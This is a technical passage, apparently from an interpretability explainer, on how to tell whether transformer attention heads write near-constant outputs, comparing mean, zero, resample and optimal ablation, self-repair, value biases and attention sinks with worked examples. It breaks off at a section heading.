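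The same problem affects heads that are active only on some kinds of text, and the small text samples that engineers use to decide what to prune from a model. Splitting the data into smaller groups does not by itself fix this, because outputs look more constant than they are when a group or sample is small. For example, a group with one output has no deviation from its own mean.

In *Summing Up The Facts* (2023), Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found this kind of dependence in Pythia-2.8b. They used prompts that combine a subject with a relation, such as "The Colosseum" and "is in the country of", and leave the model to supply the fact. They added up the outputs of all the MLP layers at the final token and multiplied the sum by the unembedding matrix. This shows how much the MLP layers directly raise or lower the score of each possible next token. On prompts with "plays the sport of", the MLP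 layers raised the scores of many sports by similar amounts, whichever athlete the prompt named. Over a range of relations, they raised the score of the correct answer less than the scores of other answers of the same kind.

In a dataset of only athletes and their sports, the MLP layers would therefore seem to add a fixed preference for sports. This evidence is about token scores and doesn't show that the output direction is fixed, since two outputs could give every sport the same score and still differ in ways that affect other tokens. It also covers only the sum of all the MLP layers, so individual layers' outputs could vary with the subject and those variations could cancel out.

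The attention heads that Chughtai and colleagues call relation heads attend mainly to the relation in a prompt and raise the logits of many answers of the right kind. Patching the top few did not reduce performance on average, and they take this as a sign that these heads hardly depend on the subject (preliminary results suggested that this is less true in larger models). Subject heads extract the same facts about a subject whatever the prompt asks. One still raised the logit of "basketball" when the prompt was "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads would therefore look constant on a dataset with one relation and many subjects, as would subject heads on a dataset with one subject and many relations.

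### Means for token types

A head's output can also depend on the current token. To check this, one can group outputs by token type (the entry in the model's vocabulary), so that every occurrence of "October" belongs to the same group. Adler and colleagues used token types to split the variance of GPT-2-small's residual stream into between-group and within-group parts. With every coordinate weighted equally, token type accounted for 90% of the variance at the input and about 25% by layer 11. Without equal weighting, the figure at the input was 40%, because a few very large coordinates dominated the variance.

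To study the heads themselves, Adler and colleagues developed what they call a mean-field analysis. It predicts a head's output from averages, and the prediction then serves as the reference in place of a single mean μ. They start with the average attention P_st that a head pays from a token of type s to all tokens of type t before it or at the same position. Texts without t count as zero, so the values for each s add up to 1. The head's predicted mean output for type s is

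Σ_t P_st v(c_t)

Here c_t is the average stream vector over all occurrences of type t, and v(c_t) is what the head would write if it attended only to that vector. The prediction would be exact if a head's attention to t were unrelated to what it reads there, and if applying v to an average gave the average of v. Across five models, the predicted output of each attention layer had an average cosine of 0.78–0.87 with the measured mean for each type, after subtracting the mean over all types.

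The prediction for a particular context also takes account of which tokens are present. Divide P_st by the average number of tokens of type t that a token of type s can attend to, and call the result w_st. This is the attention that one occurrence of t usually receives. If the context contains n_t tokens of type t, its predicted share of the attention is

â_t = n_t w_st / Σ_u n_u w_su

and the predicted output is f̂ = Σ_t â_t m_t, where m_t is the average of v over all occurrences of t. Suppose the rates are 0.1 for "the" and 0.3 for "cat". In a context with two occurrences of "the" and one of "cat", "the" gets 0.2/0.5, or 40% of the attention, and "cat" gets 60%. The order of the tokens makes no difference.

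The head's deviation is then

D = 1 − cos(f, f̂)

which is 0 if the real output f points in the predicted direction and 1 if it is perpendicular to it. Unlike the mean deviation, D ignores length, and its reference changes from one context to the next. A head that always attends to the start marker should have a D near 0, because both the real and the predicted output are the marker's fixed vector. But a head could also have a D near 0 if its output varied a great deal and the tokens in the context fully determined it. A low D therefore isn't evidence of a constant output.

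The difference between f and f̂ has two sources. Write a_t for the real attention to type t in this context and v_t for the average vector that the head reads there, weighted by attention. Then

f − f̂ = Σ_t (a_t − â_t) v_t + Σ_t â_t (v_t − m_t)

One sum comes from unusual attention, and the other from tokens whose vectors differ from their usual average.

### What happens if attention adds the same vector to every token

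Adler and colleagues tested the averages by predicting how the mean stream vector of each token type changes from layer to layer. They started with the embeddings of the 1,000 most frequent types and repeatedly applied the predicted mean outputs and the model's own MLP layers, without running the model on any text. The centred cosine between the predicted and measured means, averaged over layers, was 0.907 in GPT-2-small, 0.830 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.816 in Qwen-3-14B.

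One control made the attention query-blind by replacing the values P_st for each type s with their average over all types, so that every head reads the same mixture whatever the current token is. Attention then adds the same vector to every type, as a bias would. The cosines fell to 0.786, 0.682 and 0.430. This did not beat a simpler baseline in any of the models. That baseline ran each token alone after a start marker and gave cosines of 0.797, 0.686 and 0.521. Giving each type the attention values of another randomly chosen type lowered the cosines further, to 0.672, 0.616 and 0.245.

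These results are good evidence that attention as a whole writes different things for different tokens, even on average. They provide little evidence about any single head, because the control changed all heads in all layers at once. Many individual heads could still be near-constant. Centring also removes whatever an identical vector adds directly, so the test can detect a constant only through its effects on later layers. Part of the drop in Qwen came from a few very large coordinates. When Adler and colleagues held these at their average values, the query-blind cosine rose from 0.430 to 0.503.

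The averages came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and repeats of the main test used other corpora. For GPT-2-small, averages from books published before 1919 predicted the means on OpenWebText with a cosine of 0.826, compared with 0.910 for averages from OpenWebText itself. The corresponding figures for Gemma-2-2B were 0.743 and 0.830. Averages from the old books still did better than running each token alone, so a reference mean from one kind of English prose is useful for another. All four corpora were English prose, so the comparison did not test computer code or other languages.

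### Replacing real attention during training

The context prediction f̂ can also replace a head's real output. Adler and colleagues tried this at 19 points in the training of three Pythia models (160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters). They replaced the output of every head wherever the current token was one of the 1,000 most frequent types, which covers about 65% of positions. At the other positions, the heads computed attention as usual.

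Up to about training step 100, the replacement changed the loss (the average error in predicting the next token) by no more than a few thousandths of a nat, the unit of loss. Over the same steps, the models learned enough to lower their loss by more than three nats. The effect of the replacement grew sharply after step 128 and kept growing through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when Pythia models form induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. By 100 billion training tokens, the replacement raised the loss of the two larger models by about 2.5 to 2.8 nats. OLMo-2-7B, which has a different design and training corpus, showed a similar pattern, with a difference of 0.003 nats at its earliest available checkpoint.

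Early in training, heads spread their attention almost evenly. The attention that one occurrence of a token received varied across token types by a factor of only about 1.5 at the start of training, and by more than 20 at the end. When attention is spread evenly, a head's output is an average over the whole context, which should change little from text to text when the context is long. Early in training, heads may therefore have nearly constant outputs at late positions. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the replacement vector still depends on which tokens are present. Replacing each head's output with one fixed vector would be a stricter test.

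The size of the deviation was a poor predictor of its effect on the loss. In the two larger Pythia models, average D peaked in the middle of training and then declined, while the loss increase from the replacement kept growing. In the finished GPT-2-small, average D was 0.29 on both ordinary text and sequences of random tokens, but the replacement raised the loss by 2.36 nats on the ordinary text and lowered it by 0.82 nats on the random tokens. On prompts with a planted repetition, D was 0.46 and the replacement raised the loss by 9.19 nats.

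### Ranking heads by deviation

Adler and colleagues used a different score to rank all 144 heads of GPT-2-small. For each type of current token, they averaged the head's real outputs and its predicted outputs separately over all contexts. They subtracted the mean over types from each average, then took 1 minus the cosine between the two resulting vectors. The head's score was the average of this value over all types that occurred at least 50 times.

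The five heads that pass on position information all ranked in the top seven, with scores between 0.34 and 0.41. The top twenty also included three induction heads, with scores of 0.25–0.29, and five heads that earlier research had linked to copying names. Unusual attention accounted for most of the deviation in the induction heads, while in the name-copying heads most of it came from tokens whose vectors differed from their usual average.

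Previous-token heads, which always attend one position back, scored near the bottom. Their output changes with every preceding word, and the context prediction is usually wrong. But the errors cancel when averaged over contexts, because a head's average output depends only on which words usually precede the current one. Duplicate-token heads also scored near zero. They attend to the current token itself, so their output depends largely on the token's type and can differ completely between types.

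A head's place in this ranking therefore doesn't show whether it writes a nearly constant output. A head that does can still rank high, because centring removes its overall mean. If a head wrote (100, 3) for half the token types and (100, −3) for the rest, its score would depend only on how well the averages predicted the second coordinate.

### Function vectors

The part of an output that is constant within a task can be enough to make a model perform the task. As Adler and colleagues recount, Todd and colleagues showed this in 2024 for GPT-J and other large models. They took a small set of heads, averaged each head's output over prompts with examples of a task, such as "hot: cold, fast: slow", and summed the averages. When they added the resulting vector to the residual stream on an unrelated prompt, the model performed the task. For example, the antonym vector can make the model complete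 "good:" with "bad" without any examples in the prompt.

Todd and colleagues call this a function vector. In the terms used here, it is a sum of task means. It encodes that the task is to find antonyms, but not which word's antonym the model has to find. You can compute a task mean however much the outputs vary within the task, so a working function vector doesn't show that the heads it was computed from have near-constant outputs.

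Adler and colleagues tested whether subtracting a reference mean helps. They took each head's task mean at the colon before the answer and subtracted the head's predicted mean output for colons in ordinary text. They compared results with and without subtraction on six tasks in Gemma-2-2B, using ten heads per task. When they chose the heads by Todd and colleagues' method, which tests how far each head's average output restores the right answer on corrupted prompts, subtraction improved accuracy on five tasks and made no difference on the sixth. Accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.82 on antonyms and from 0.47 to 0.87 on past tenses. A plausible reason is that the heads already write their usual output on the new prompt, and the unsubtracted mean adds it a second time.

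That can't be the whole explanation. When Adler and colleagues chose the heads with the longest difference vectors, subtraction reduced accuracy slightly on three tasks and from 0.38 to 0.26 on translation. On the other two tasks, capitals and currencies, these heads almost never produced a correct answer with or without subtraction, although Todd and colleagues' selection reached 0.91 on capitals. So the heads whose output changes most between ordinary text and a task are not always the ones the task depends on.

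In GPT-2-small, a much smaller model, the subtracted vector for capitals made the model name a capital city on all 120 test prompts, but almost never the right one. The average without the subtraction didn't produce a capital on any of them.

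## Testing the constant part and the varying part by ablation

Ablation tests whether the rest of the model uses what a component writes, which directional consistency, the norm and the mean deviation don't measure. Researchers change the component's output while the model runs and measure how much worse the predictions become. Every output is a mean μ plus a deviation δ(x), so they can keep both parts, only the mean, only the deviation, or neither, which gives four runs on the same texts.

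### Four runs

| Output in this run | Name | Average squared change in the output | For outputs (10, 1) and (10, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ + δ(x) | Unmodified model | None | 0 |
| μ | Mean ablation | Average squared deviation | 1 |
| δ(x) | Mean subtraction | Squared length of μ | 100 |
| Zero vector | Zero ablation | Average squared norm | 101 |

Mean ablation replaces a component's output f(x) with its mean μ, which removes all information about the input but keeps the constant part. Mean subtraction removes the constant part instead. Because μ is the same for every input, f(x) − μ contains exactly the same information as f(x), so if subtracting the mean makes the predictions worse, the cause must be the missing constant. Zero ablation removes both parts, and comparing it with mean ablation shows what μ contributes when there is no variation around it.

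The next table gives the expected effect on the loss (the model's prediction error) for three kinds of component.

| Component | Mean ablation | Mean subtraction | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-like, and the model needs the constant | Little change | Large increase | Large increase |
| Input-dependent, with an unimportant mean | Large increase | Little change | Large increase |
| Unused on these texts | Little change | Little change | Little change |

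Zero ablation alone can't tell a bias from an input-dependent component, and mean ablation alone can't tell a bias from an unused one. (Engineers who remove heads to make a model faster mostly need the mean ablation result, since they can keep μ as a bias.)

The size of the change also matters. For the outputs (10, 1) and (10, −1), zero ablation moves each output about ten times as far as mean ablation, so it would probably do more damage even if later layers were equally sensitive to the constant and varying parts.

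If all three changes raise the loss, the model may need the two parts together. Suppose a component writes 4 on half the inputs and 6 on the other half, and a later neuron subtracts 5 and outputs the result if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. The neuron outputs 0 for the first half and 1 for the second. If we keep only the mean, μ = 5, it always outputs 0. The same happens if we keep only the deviations, δ(x) = −1 or 1, or use zero ablation. Each change gives an average squared error of 0.5. δ(x) contains all the information about the input, but it affects the neuron's output only when μ is also present.

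### Which mean, and which measure of damage

Replacing an output with its mean requires choosing which outputs to average. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 prompts, separately for each token position. This preserves differences between positions, so a head that only passes on information about position would look unimportant. A single mean over all positions would also remove those differences.

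Prompts of unequal length cause another problem, because only the longest prompt reaches the last position. The mean there is that prompt's own output, which identifies the prompt. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses "mean-ablate" for a different operation, which makes a head attend equally to the current position and all earlier ones. The head then writes an average over the tokens in the text, and this average still changes from one text to another.

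The damage from an ablation can be measured as a drop in accuracy or as a change in the model's predictions. Li and Janson measured the change in predictions, using the KL divergence between the intact and the ablated model's probabilities. If a component's variation makes some answers right and equally many others wrong, removing that variation leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the divergence positive. Divergence is therefore the stricter test of whether a component acts as a constant.

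### When mean ablation changes little

A small effect under mean ablation shows that these predictions don't depend much on the component's variation, but the variation itself may still be large. Suppose a component writes (1, 10) on half the inputs and (1, −10) on the other half, and no later component reads the second coordinate. Replacing the output with its mean, (1, 0), then affects later components only through the divisor in the normalisation step. Yet the output's directional consistency is only 0.10, and its constant share is 1%.

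An average can also hide rare but large effects. If mean ablation raises the loss by 1 nat on one input in a hundred and doesn't change it on the others, the average loss rises by only 0.01 nats.

The small model trained on number sequences, mentioned earlier for its bias-like head, shows how easily a mean ablation result can be read too broadly. The model, from *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, has three layers with eight attention heads each. It receives a sequence of vectors, each equal to a fixed number times the previous one plus a fixed vector, and must predict the next vector without being given either constant. The bias-like heads are in the middle layer, which the paper calls the first because it counts from zero.

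These heads contribute almost nothing directly to the prediction. Replacing their output with its mean over 1,000 samples caused the small rise in squared error reported earlier, from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The paper concludes that the heads' outputs do not depend significantly on the inputs, and that the heads are therefore less useful than others.

The errors have only one significant digit, so the true increase could be anything from almost nothing to a factor of about five. But the error stays small compared with the data, where the largest vector in each sequence has an average squared coordinate between 0.025 and 0.1. The result therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that the model can do this task well without the heads' variation.

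It is much less clear whether the outputs are constant. Most of these heads attend mainly to the second vector in the sequence, which varies between sequences, so their outputs should vary too unless the W_OV matrix removes the difference. Measuring R and the constant share would show whether they do. The paper also doesn't report a zero ablation, so the heads could be writing a constant that the model needs or could be unused.

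### When zero ablation changes a lot

A large effect under zero ablation is weak evidence that a component does input-dependent work, because the model may only have lost a constant that later layers rely on. The same paper gives the example of a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. Removing it could greatly harm the model's performance even though its output is the same for every input.

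Zero ablation can also put the model into a state that never occurred in training, where its behaviour is hard to predict. This can happen at the normalisation step, for example. In the Pythia-160M test described earlier, zero ablation always lowered the final divisor. Rushing and Nanda found that mean ablation lowered it on 98.75% of the tokens, and replacing the head's output with its output from unrelated text lowered it on 90.66%.

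Rushing and Nanda also studied a head in the last attention layer of the same model. In Pythia, attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after this head. Setting the head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's score even when the head had been pushing that score up. They suggest either holding the normalisation's divisor at its original value or avoiding zero ablation.

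Li and Janson point out that zero would be a neutral value if components had been randomly switched off during training. But such training would also encourage components to become redundant with each other, which makes the model harder to interpret.

### A feature in Gemma-2-2B

An independent researcher found a case where zero and mean ablation gave opposite results. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. A sparse autoencoder approximates each vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, here 100 out of about 16,000. One feature was active mainly at the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. The researcher ablated layer-12 heads one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences to find out which head activates this feature. Each sequence contained the token pair A B and ended with A again,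 so B was the natural next token.

| Head | Change in feature, zero ablation | Change in feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | About 0 | +14% |

Comparing the mean-ablation and zero-ablation columns shows how much each head's mean output contributes to the feature. With head 3's output replaced by its mean, the feature was at 107% of its usual activation, and with the mean removed too, it was at 43%, so the mean accounts for 64 percentage points. By the same calculation, the means of heads 6, 0 and 2 raise the feature by 13, 23 and about 14 points. Zero ablation alone had suggested that head 3 drives the feature, because it removes the mean along with the variation. It also made head 2 seem irrelevant, because the effects of removing head 2's mean and its variation cancelled.

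The researcher attributes the disagreement to the heads never having output exactly zero during training. An equally good explanation is that the feature normally receives a constant from head 3. Subtracting the mean from head 3's output would help test this. If it also cut the feature by about 57%, the missing constant would be enough to explain the drop, because subtracting the mean removes no information about the input.

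These results do not show that head 3 writes a near-constant vector in general. The reference mean came from the same artificial sequences, which all contained a repetition. If head 3 responds to repetition, the mean includes part of that response, and mean ablation leaves that part in place. Ablating with a mean taken over ordinary text could give a different result.

The researcher also cautions that the effect sizes come from one run on one layer of one model, although the qualitative finding held for three separately trained autoencoders. The experiment didn't include natural repetitions or outputs copied from other sequences. Mean ablation of single heads also can't distinguish between a feature that needs small contributions from many heads and one where any of several heads can produce it alone.

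A second feature, active inside repeated phrasing, instead fell by about 30% under both zero and mean ablation of head 6. This is expected when a feature depends on a head's variation and hardly at all on its mean.

### Mean ablation in a reasoning model

Mean ablation needs a suitable reference, which some tasks don't provide. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, had this problem with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that learned to solve problems step by step by imitating a larger one. They compared the circuits for mathematics before and after this training. They called heads that appeared only in the later circuits "reasoning heads" and those only in the earlier circuits "base heads".

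In a pilot experiment on AMC, a set of problems from American mathematics competitions, Park and colleagues replaced the outputs of five reasoning heads with their means for each position. The score fell from about 60 to about 50. Doing the same to five base heads had the same effect. Based on this, they call mean ablation "weakly discriminative", and they used zero ablation for their main results.

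They have good reason to distrust the mean, because the prompts differ in length, content and stage of the solution, and an average over them may not resemble anything a head would write at a particular point. But the equal drops could also be correct, since the variation in the two groups may matter equally, and a test isn't more accurate just because it produces a larger difference between them.

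Zero ablation did not separate the groups in the expected way. On AMC, removing reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, while removing base heads lowered it to 53.0. Removing heads from circuits for trivia questions reduced the score to zero on all four benchmarks. This could come from losing a constant that the whole model relies on, but the pilot didn't include mean ablation of the trivia heads. In the 7B version of the model, removing trivia heads raised the score on AIME 2024, a harder competition, from 40.0 to 50.0.

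Park and colleagues conclude from a large drop under zero ablation only that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them, which is reasonable. Removing more of the heads' output also does not always have a larger effect. In Qwen3-8B with its step-by-step mode turned off, removing a group of heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 30.0 to 36.6, but halving their outputs lowered it to 20.0. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so these differences amount to two and three problems and could be partly noise.

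### Resample ablation

Resample ablation replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another input, chosen at random. The replacement carries no information about the current input, but it is always a vector that the component writes for some input. Mean ablation may insert a vector that the component never writes. For example, if a component writes (5, 0) for half of inputs and (−5, 0) for the other half, its mean output is the zero vector, so mean ablation is the same as zero ablation.

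Resample ablation also moves the output further than mean ablation does. The difference between two outputs is δ(x) − δ(x′), and its average squared length is twice the average squared deviation because x and x′ are independent. This average is still small for a near-constant component, so resample ablation should barely affect the model. When the constant share is below one half, resample ablation moves the output further than zero ablation does.

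A resampled output can also cause the spoofing described earlier. Li and Janson give an example with two inputs and two labels, where the model depends entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. If the model lost that information and responded sensibly, it would give each label a probability of one half, and the loss would be log 2, or about 0.69. If the component's output instead comes from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

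The choice of texts also affects how much damage resample ablation does. It did relatively little on a task where all prompts shared one template, and much more on a task with several templates. When sentence structures differ, a vector computed at a name in one prompt may be inserted at a verb in another.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the constant vector a that minimises g(a), the average damage when the component always writes a. Optimal ablation can never do more damage than mean or zero ablation, because μ and zero are among the constants it chooses from. It also can't do more damage than resample ablation. The damage from resample ablation is the average of g(a) over the component's outputs, and an average can't be lower than the minimum.

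When everything after the component is linear and damage is measured by squared error, the mean is the best constant. The linear map may vary with the input, but it has to be independent of the component's output. Real models are not linear, so another constant can do less damage. For the component that writes 4 or 6, the mean makes the later neuron output 0 every time, with an average squared error of 0.5. A constant of 5.5 makes it output 0.5 every time, which lowers the error to 0.25.

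No formula gives the best constant for a real model, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The guarantee applies only to the true minimum on the data used for the search, so a constant found this way could be slightly worse than the mean on new data. For attention heads, they substitute the constant before the output projection, so that the result always lies among the directions the head can write.

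Their comparison in GPT-2-small, mentioned earlier, used the indirect-object task, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". It included counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same prompt with random other names. This mainly removes information about the names and keeps most other information about the sentence. The table covers all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, each ablated on its own.

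| Method | Average damage | Optimal damage as a share of this method's (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Average damage was about 30% lower under mean ablation than under zero ablation. With the best constant it was 94% lower, although that constant carries no more information about the prompt than the mean or zero. So a large effect under mean ablation doesn't prove that the model needed the component's information, because the mean may just have been a bad value for later layers to receive. For the median component, counterfactual ablation did nearly as little damage as the best constant. But the average damage from counterfactual ablation was more than eight times as high,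 so a minority of components must account for most of that difference.

Optimal ablation is most useful when mean ablation does a lot of damage. If a good constant avoids nearly all of that damage, the model can perform the task without the component's variation, though it may do so in an unusual way. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constant could activate a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. For some components, every constant may also be somewhat misleading to later layers, and then the damage measured with even the best constant is greater than the value of the lost information.

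### How later components compensate

All of these tests measure the combined response of everything after the ablated component. Later components often make up for part of what is missing, which researchers call self-repair. To measure it, Rushing and Nanda start with a head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the correct next token's logit without passing through any later component. They define

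self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" used resample ablation on a million tokens of ordinary training text. It found that later components compensate for the removal of many heads in Pythia-1B, an effect called self-repair, and it found similar results in other models. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. Each test of a component's variation should therefore use many texts, and a head that contributes a lot directly could still show a small average effect when ablated.

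Some self-repair comes from the final normalisation. If ablation changes the divisor from S to S′, and nothing else after the head changes, then

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15 and the divisor shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and losing a direct effect of 0.5 subtracts 0.5 × 1.02 = 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21 without any later component compensating. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they regard this as a rough indication because the fractions vary so much.

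Another mechanism is called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often made up for a noticeable part of a missing head's effect. For one head, the strongest such neuron compensated for at least 10% of the direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons compensate on different text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

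Other heads can also take over from the ones removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an example from the indirect-object task in GPT-2-small, where "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the answer. Head 6 in layer 10 normally adds only 0.07 to the logit difference between the correct and the wrong name. After the main name movers were removed, it added 0.21, while the contribution of a randomly chosen comparison head stayed near zero. A test on the intact model would have suggested that head 6 hardly matters.

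*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text in Pythia-410M, one after another. As more were removed, backup heads responded more strongly, and heads that normally suppress copying did so less, almost stopping by the tenth removal. This compensation still didn't match what the removed heads had contributed, in this model or in others. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so at least part of that response depends on other routes through the model.

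"Repair" may be a misleading word for some of this compensation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the apparent compensation is largely opposition already present in the intact model. On the indirect-object task, it identifies seven heads whose responses follow its proposed rule, and all seven normally oppose the output of the removed heads. Anti-erasure fits this account, but head 6 in layer 10 fits less well, because its contribution was slightly positive before the ablation and tripled after it.

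Repeating the four runs with the outputs of all later components and the final divisor held at their original values can show whether later components were compensating for the ablation. Only the component's direct effect can then change the predictions. If mean ablation does much more damage in the repeated runs, the component's variation matters directly and later components were compensating for its loss. If the damage is small in both sets of runs, later components probably weren't compensating for the loss of a direct effect, but backup components could still be making up for the loss of an indirect one. Ablating the suspected backups together with the component tests for this.

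## How attention heads come to write the same vector

An attention head can write nearly the same vector at every position, even though it computes that vector from the text. This can happen because the vectors it averages have a part in common, which averaging preserves, or because nearly all of its attention goes to one token whose vector hardly changes between texts.

### The part that all values share

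At each position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the current position's query with another position's key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The head averages the values with these weights and applies the output projection, which is linear, so one can also project each value before averaging. Let vⱼ be the projected value at position j, and write it as a shared vector plus a remainder, vⱼ = c + wⱼ. The head's output at position i is then

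Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ = c Σⱼ aᵢⱼ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ wⱼ = c + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ wⱼ

because the weights add up to one. The shared vector c reaches the output unchanged, whether the head attends to one token or to a thousand. If the values are (3, 1), (3, −2) and (3, 5), the first coordinate of the output is 3 for any attention pattern.

The attention pattern does affect how much of the remainder remains in the head's output. Suppose c has a squared length of 1, and the remainders have an average squared length of 9, average to zero and are unrelated to each other. A head that attends to a single token has a constant share of 1/10. For a head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, the remainders mostly cancel, leaving an average squared length of 0.09 and raising the constant share to 0.92.

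All of this depends on the attention weights adding up to one. Sigmoid attention, a variant described in the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), computes each weight separately, so their sum can differ from one. The part of the head's output that comes from c is then c multiplied by that sum, so it keeps its direction but changes length with the input.

### Value biases

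Some models add a trained vector b_V to every value, which gives the values an explicit shared part. The output projection W_O turns b_V into W_O b_V, which the head adds at every position of every text. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) derives this result and compares value biases with the biases that many models add to queries and keys. A key bias has no effect because it shifts all the scores at a given position by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. A query bias changes the attention weights because it shifts some scores more than others.

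Gröger and colleagues point out that key biases do matter in models with rotary embeddings. These embeddings rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so the same key bias changes the attention score by a different amount at each position. The result for value biases still holds, because rotary embeddings don't change the values.

Namazifar and colleagues also changed the biases in trained models. They ran 100 sentences from Wikipedia's article on machine learning through two sizes of RoBERTa and BART, and compared the final hidden states before and after each change. Even drastic changes to the key biases moved no coordinate by more than 0.0001, which they attribute to rounding. Setting RoBERTa-base's value biases to zero moved at least one coordinate by more than 1. In RoBERTa-large, random value biases between −5 and 5 lowered accuracy on a two-way sentiment task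 from 96% to 49%, while random query biases lowered it to 70%.

The accuracy test shows that a wrong constant can ruin a model, but not that the model needs the constant it learned. Random biases add a large vector that the model wasn't trained with in every attention layer. Setting the value biases to zero is a fairer test, but the only reported result is the largest change in any coordinate, which could come from one of the few very large coordinates discussed earlier.

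Many newer models have no value biases. Of the 18 language models that Gröger and colleagues studied, 13 had no bias terms, and the other five, all from the Qwen2.5 family, had them only on queries, keys and values. Even without a bias, the values at different positions can share a part. LayerNorm adds a trained offset to every vector it normalises, and the value matrix turns this offset into the same vector at every position. RMSNorm has no offset, but if the normalised stream vectors have a non-zero mean, the value matrix usually turns that mean into a shared part too.

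Changing a value bias by δ changes the attention layer's output by W_O δ for every input, but the following MLP layer can respond to this constant change differently for each input. Gröger and colleagues proved that no change to attention parameters can shift the combined output of the attention and MLP layers by the same non-zero vector for all inputs. The proof applies to designs in which the MLP layer reads the stream after attention has written to it, and "all inputs" means every possible stream vector, including ones that no text produces.

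When the stream vectors are very long, the shift hardly changes the MLP layer's normalised input, so the attention layer must supply the whole constant itself. For shorter stream vectors, the total change can stay the same only if the shift doesn't change the MLP layer's output. Because the normalised input also doesn't depend on the stream vector's length, an MLP layer whose output never changed with shifts in one direction would have to give the same output for every input.

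### How one token collects the attention

A head can also write a near-constant vector when its values have little in common. Softmax gives position j the weight

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

where sⱼ is its score. Every weight is positive and the weights add up to one, so the head can't attend to nothing. A head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word still has to distribute all of its attention when there isn't one.

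Trained models often put this attention on a token that says little about the text, which is called an attention sink. If the sink's score is higher than those of n other tokens by the same gap g, it receives the weight

p = 1 / (1 + n exp(−g))

With 100 other tokens, a gap of 7.55 gives the sink 95% of the attention. With 1,000 other tokens and the same gap, its share falls to 66%. A head could therefore write a steadier vector on short texts than on long ones, unless the gap grows with the length of the text.

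The first token is a convenient sink because every later position can attend to it. According to Su and colleagues, it receives more attention than any other token in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. The most attended token doesn't necessarily receive nearly all of the attention, though. In one model they cite, the first token received 46.7% of the attention, averaged across layers, and 83% in one layer.

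The definition of a sink also varies. One criterion in the survey requires the attention a token receives, summed over all positions, to exceed the average token's by a large factor, such as 1,000. The attention weights at each position sum to one, so the average token also receives a total of one, and no token can meet that threshold in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

### From a sink to a near-constant output

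Suppose a head puts weight p on a sink with projected value v_s. Its output is

p v_s + (1 − p) r

where r is the weighted average of the other values. Let v_s be (2, 0), and let r be (0, 3) on half the inputs and (0, −3) on the other half. With p = 0.95, the head writes (1.9, 0.15) or (1.9, −0.15). With p = 0.5, it writes (1, 1.5) or (1, −1.5).

| Sink value | Sink weight | R | Constant share | Average norm | Mean deviation |
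|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 1.91 | 0.15 |
| (2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.308 | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| (0.02, 0) | 0.95 | 0.126 | 0.016 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Lowering the weight to 0.5 makes the mean deviation ten times as large but hardly changes the norm. The last row shows that a strong sink doesn't guarantee a constant direction. If the sink's value is near zero, it contributes almost nothing, and the remaining output is short and variable.

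The weight must also be steady across inputs. If it is 0.95 on half of them and 0.5 on the rest, the constant share is 0.61, even though v_s never changes. An attention map alone can't show that a head is near-constant, because it gives the weights but not the length of v_s.

### Why the sink's value can be fixed

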